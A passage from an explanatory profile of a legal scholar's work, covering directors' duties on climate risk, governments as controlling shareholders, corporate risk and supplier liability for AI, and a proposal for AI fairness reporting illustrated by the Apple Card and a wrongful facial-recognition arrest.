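When Lim wrote, there appeared to have been no such shareholder suit over climate change in Singapore, so Lim pointed to litigation elsewhere. In Poland, an environmental group bought shares in the power company Enea and persuaded a court to invalidate a resolution approving a new coal plant. The case shows that company law can stop a project, but not how a Singapore judge would treat a director. Lim's argument is also limited because it requires directors only to take climate risk into account, so a board that studies the risk carefully and still decides to burn coal may have done its duty. Lim later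 wrote a 2022 article with Umakanth Varottil on enforcement in common law Asia.

### Governments as controlling shareholders

If a government controls a power company, the decision to build a coal plant may really be the government's. Lim notes in the white paper that the Companies Act treats a person as a director if the directors habitually follow that person's instructions. A government that influences a board only occasionally could fall outside that definition.

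In "The Government Controlling Shareholder as a Fiduciary" (2024), which grew out of a keynote lecture at University College London, Lim applies the idea of the controller as a fiduciary to climate management and litigation. This follows fairly directly from his earlier work. If climate change threatens a company's long-term value, and a controller must act in good faith to protect that value, then a government has to consider climate risk when it uses its control. If a government voted for the coal plant to keep electricity cheap before an election, the company could have a claim against both the government and the company's directors under the duties in Lim's 2019 book.

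Such a claim would face the enforcement problems Lim had already identified, which are worst when the defendant is a government. The duty also protects the company rather than the climate, so a government could defend a polluting plant by showing that the plant served the company's long-term value.

*The Oxford Handbook of Climate Change and Private Law*, which Lim edited with Douglas Kysar, covers private law as a whole, not only company law. Lim wrote the chapter on corporate law and governance and is listed as an author of the introduction. In the March 2026 CV, Lim dates the handbook to 2026 and gives its length as 888 pages, but lists both chapters as forthcoming.

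## How did Lim come to write about artificial intelligence, and what does Lim argue?

Lim came to AI through company law and work with Iris Chiu, a professor of company law and financial regulation at University College London. The first AI articles in Lim's CV are two written with Chiu and published in 2021. Lim does not appear to have explained this interest in AI in print. The closest to an explanation is a Berkman Klein Center profile, which presents private law, AI and sustainability as parts of one enquiry into how the law could advance "social and ecological justice".

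One of the main ideas in Lim's work on AI came from sustainability, Lim's earlier subject. Beate Sjåfjell and Christopher Bruner had proposed a "thick" conception of sustainability, in which a company's social responsibilities are part of how it does business and not an extra. In *Managing Corporations' Risk in Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, Chiu and Lim (2021) extend this to AI as a "thick and broad" conception of corporate responsibility. A company deciding whether to install an AI system should therefore consider customers, workers and communities as well as the savings.

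Chiu also contributed a lot to *B2B Artificial Intelligence Transactions*, which Lim published alone the following year. Lim (2022) thanks Chiu for input without which the article "would not have materialised". In their 2021 paper, Chiu and Lim had already raised one of its main legal questions, whether a company that buys AI is buying goods or a service. They cited a work by "Lim & Chiu" on the point, so the 2022 article may have begun as a joint project.

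### The risks of adopting AI

The 2021 paper is about companies that use machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in full. Chiu and Lim think the main danger is that its results are unpredictable, even if it works well most of the time. They divide the resulting risks into four kinds:

- **Legal:** the company may break a contract or injure someone, as when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It was unclear how the law of negligence applied to a machine's decisions.
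- **Regulatory:** software that checks for money laundering may rest on a wrong reading of the rules, and a company that feeds personal data into a system may breach data protection law.
- **Reputational:** Facebook lost public trust after Cambridge Analytica harvested its users' data for political advertising.
- **Operational and financial:** a system may simply lose money, as one did for clients of the investment firm Tyndaris.

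A single failure can involve several of these. A biased credit-scoring system, for example, could bring lawsuits, a fine and bad publicity. Chiu and Lim therefore want boards to make the strategic decisions about AI themselves and to keep reviewing them. They discuss proposals for a board committee on new technology and for a chief innovation officer responsible for using it properly. They also want companies to coordinate their departments, consult the people a system affects and disclose how they manage the risks. They argue that companies should consider setting money aside for people their systems harm, whether or not the law requires compensation.

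Nearly all of this is voluntary, which is a weakness by Lim's own standards. In the same year, Lim and Puchniak argued that voluntary stewardship codes would probably not restrain controlling shareholders without binding law. Chiu and Lim relied on companies because AI legislation was still slow and tentative. Since then, legislatures have passed the EU AI Act, the Colorado AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, all of which Lim and Akdemir (2026) cite in *Same Words, Different Worlds*.

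The paper's account of the technology is also out of date. In 2021 Chiu and Lim called general AI, which can handle many kinds of task, "rudimentary". That description does not fit later general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which a judge described in remarks on the Singapore Courts website as "getting steadily and substantially better".

In the other 2021 article, *Technology vs Ideology*, Chiu and Lim predicted that AI would probably not fully replace directors or managers in the foreseeable future. They reasoned that the shareholders and directors who shape company law would welcome tools that made their decisions more efficient but resist any that took away their power. The forecast rests on these incentives, so better software alone does not refute it.

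### Who is liable when a supplier's AI fails?

Many companies lack AI experts and buy systems from a supplier. In the 2022 article, Lim asks who should bear the loss under English law if such a system fails. Lim rejects the assumptions that only the supplier can be liable and that nobody is liable because the system acts "autonomously".

The buyer may share responsibility because it often provides some of the data. Lim's main example is a system that the accounting firm Deloitte built to check clients' employment taxes. Deloitte entered the tax rules, while the client helped select data from its own payroll and ledgers. Deloitte would be at fault if the system gave bad advice because Deloitte had left out a regulation, but the client might have to bear some or all of the loss if it had provided inaccurate payroll data.

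Lim divides the work into three stages. The parties can agree who is responsible for what, but if they do not, Lim proposes a default rule that makes the party best placed to deal with a problem responsible for it:

- **Data management** covers choosing, labelling and entering data, which may be inaccurate, incomplete or unrepresentative. Supplier and buyer would usually share responsibility.
- **System development and implementation** covers training, testing and use. The supplier would bear most of the responsibility, but the buyer could be at fault for misusing the system or for following a recommendation that an expert should have rejected.
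- **External threat management** covers hacking and theft of data. The buyer would usually be responsible, though not necessarily if the hackers succeeded because the supplier had tested the system badly.

Lim illustrates the development stage with a dispute in the English High Court. Tyndaris managed investments for a company called VWM, using a supercomputer that ran on machine learning. The system was supposed to gauge investors' mood from news and social media and then make trading decisions. VWM lost about $22 million and told Tyndaris to stop trading. Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what the supercomputer could do. Lim relies on questions raised in the court documents rather than on a finding of fault. These were whether Tyndaris had enough expertise to operate the supercomputer, had tested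 it properly and had used it as the contract required.

Under Lim's scheme, almost all the responsibility in this dispute would fall on Tyndaris, because it operated the supercomputer and VWM's complaint had nothing to do with hacking. Lim acknowledges in a footnote that the supercomputer was more or less ready-made and did not need the buyer's data. The case therefore illustrates the importance of testing better than it illustrates shared responsibility, the more original part of Lim's argument. The same problem arises when a company pays to use a general-purpose model that its developer has already trained, an arrangement that has become much more common since 2022.

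Lim argues that the buyer need only show that the supplier's carelessness deprived it of a real chance of a better result, even if a supplier in Tyndaris's position might blame the loss on the unpredictability of machine learning. If proper testing would have given VWM a 40% chance of avoiding the $22 million loss, for instance, a court might award it $8.8 million. Lim accepts that nobody may be able to calculate the chance exactly and would leave courts to estimate it case by case. Lim adds that if unpredictability were a complete defence, no supplier of machine learning could ever be liable.

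What the buyer must prove also depends on which statute applies. The Sale of Goods Act 1979 makes a seller liable if goods are not of satisfactory quality or reasonably fit for their purpose, even if the seller was careful. The Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a service provider only to use reasonable care and skill. Lim argues that most of these contracts are for services, because the parties are essentially contracting for skill and labour. English cases were divided on whether software counts as goods, but Lim thinks the better view is that it does not.

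Lim also thinks the standard of reasonable care is fairer because it lets a court take the buyer's mistakes into account. In *Trebor Bassett v ADT* (2012), a supplier had carelessly designed a fire suppression system for a confectionery factory. A fire that started in the popcorn production area destroyed the factory. The court nevertheless held the factory's owner responsible for 75% of the loss, because the owner had not installed sprinklers or separated that area from the rest of the building.

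The drawback is that buyers must prove carelessness in a system that the supplier understands far better. As a solution, Lim proposes that buyers and suppliers keep joint records of the data that went into the system, where it came from and how it changed. These records would help only if the parties started keeping them before anything went wrong.

Suppliers may also try to exclude their liability by contract. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires such clauses to be reasonable. Lim expects a clause that excludes liability at all three stages to fail, since a client that only handed over its payroll data, for example, may know little about the testing. A clause that caps damages at a justified sum, or excludes liability only for the buyer's own data, would be more likely to stand. This prediction is less certain than the rest of Lim's argument because, as Lim notes, judges who favour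 freedom of contract may uphold a clause between businesses of equal bargaining power.

### Reporting on whether AI is fair

Later in 2022, Lim and Yap Jia Qing, a visiting researcher at NUS, applied a technique from Lim's work on sustainability to AI. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Yap and Lim, 2022) proposes that companies report on the fairness of their AI much as they report on ESG matters, on a comply-or-explain basis. The EU AI Act was then only a proposal, and companies disclosed little about their AI. Microsoft's 2021 annual report ran to more than 100 pages but had fewer than ten sentences on the risks of AI.

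Under the proposal, a company would disclose:

- all its uses of machine learning, with detailed reports on systems whose predictions or decisions directly affect individuals;
- which measures of fairness it chose, why it chose them and what it gave up by doing so;
- what it did to reduce bias;
- the data it used to train its systems or, if it kept the data private, the results of an independent audit.

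A company has to choose between measures because they can conflict. Simply removing race or gender from the data does not work, since a system can infer them from other information, such as where a person shops. Researchers have therefore developed measures that compare results between groups. For a bank deciding on loans, the main ones are:

- **Demographic parity:** the bank approves the same percentage of each group.
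- **Equality of odds:** people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, and so do people who would default.
- **Equality of opportunity:** only people who would repay need to have the same chance in each group.
- **Equalised calibration:** a risk score means the same thing in each group, so if 80% of men with a certain score default, 80% of women with that score do too.

Suppose a bank's system labels 100 applicants from each of two groups as high or low risk, with these results:

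| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20 people, of whom 12 would default | 60 people, of whom 36 would default |
| Low risk | 80 people, of whom 8 would default | 40 people, of whom 4 would default |

The system satisfies equalised calibration because its labels are equally reliable for both groups. In each, 60% of the people labelled high risk would default, as would 10% of those labelled low risk. But it does not satisfy equality of odds. If the bank rejects everyone labelled high risk, it turns away 10% of the people in group A who would have repaid (8 of 80) and 40% of those in group B (24 of 60). It also approves 40% of the defaulters in group A but only 10% of those in group B.

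The two measures conflict because the groups default at different rates, 20% and 40%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when such rates differ, no system that makes mistakes can satisfy both measures. The bank could equalise its errors by using different cut-offs for the two groups, but then "high risk" would mean something different for each group.

Yap and Lim do not say which measure companies should use, because that depends on which mistakes do more harm. In a test for early diabetes, for example, missing a case is worse than a false alarm. The developer might therefore reasonably make sure the test misses the same proportion of cases in every group, and accept that some groups will have more false alarms.

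### The Apple Card

Yap and Lim apply their proposal to the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the bank had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was 10 times his wife's.

The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no violation of fair lending law. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who shared their finances could still get different credit limits if, for example, only one was named on the mortgage.

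The case therefore shows that the bank explained its decisions badly, not that it discriminated. Yap and Lim argue that fairness reporting could have reduced or prevented the transparency and communication problems the regulator found. Goldman Sachs would have had to report how it compared men with women, how it compared similar individuals, and anything it had done to reduce bias. It would also have had to release anonymised data or commission an audit. They add that even a full list of the factors in the credit model would have reduced misunderstandings.

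American law bars lenders from deliberately taking gender into account, so a bank that adjusted its model to treat women more equally could reveal a breach by disclosing the adjustment. Yap and Lim recognise this problem, which gives a cautious bank a reason to explain rather than comply.

Lim argued in 2020 that comply or explain works poorly where investors cannot punish a weak explanation. The fairness proposal partly addresses this by requiring an audit when a company withholds its data. Yap and Lim also suggest rewards for whistleblowers and sanctions for companies that deliberately leave out fairness measures without explaining why. But an auditor the company chose might be no more independent than a sustainability assessor chosen the same way.

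Their other case study is about a system that was less accurate for some groups than for others. Police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams, an African American man, after facial recognition software from DataWorks Plus falsely matched him to a shoplifter. The software included components from two other companies. A US government study of more than 100 systems, including those two companies', had found that African American and Asian faces were 10 to 100 times more likely than white faces to be falsely identified. Yap and Lim argue that Detroit's civilian oversight board could have judged the software better if DataWorks Plus had reported error rates for each group.

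Yap and Lim accept that an annual report could miss changes in a system's data during the year. Companies might also complain that the proposal holds AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Yap and Lim reply that people can inspect the data behind an AI system, but not all the experiences that influence a loan officer.

### Later work and current projects

At the end of the 2022 article on suppliers and buyers, Lim wrote that private law can adapt to new technology, but left open whether it should recognise AI systems as autonomous. In *Law by Algorithm* (2023), Lim took up the related question of legal personality for AI, which companies already have.

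*The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Lim edited with Phillip Morgan of the University of York, covers the field more widely. In the *Introduction*, Lim and Morgan (2024) ask whether existing private law can deal with AI and how reform could reduce the risks while keeping the benefits. Ben Wong (2024), reviewing the book in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, expected businesses and governments to keep investing heavily in AI.

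Lim and Pangyue Cheng have written about the relationship between the Chinese government and private AI companies. In their 2026 article, Lim and Ilya Akdemir compare China's courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia. They argue that in the common law countries, transparency about AI is meant to help the parties challenge its use, whereas in China it is meant to help the authorities supervise the courts. They conclude that countries can agree on the wording of an international standard without agreeing on what it means, so drafters should make each side's assumptions explicit.

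TRAIL, the research centre that Lim co-directs, planned a conference on AI governance and liability for the end of 2026, according to its *Year in Review 2025* (2026). The Berkman Klein Center lists two current projects of Lim's. One is a comparative study of how courts use AI, which is also the subject of Lim's article with Akdemir. The other is a theory of "AI diminishment harm", a term that Lim does not appear to have defined in print.
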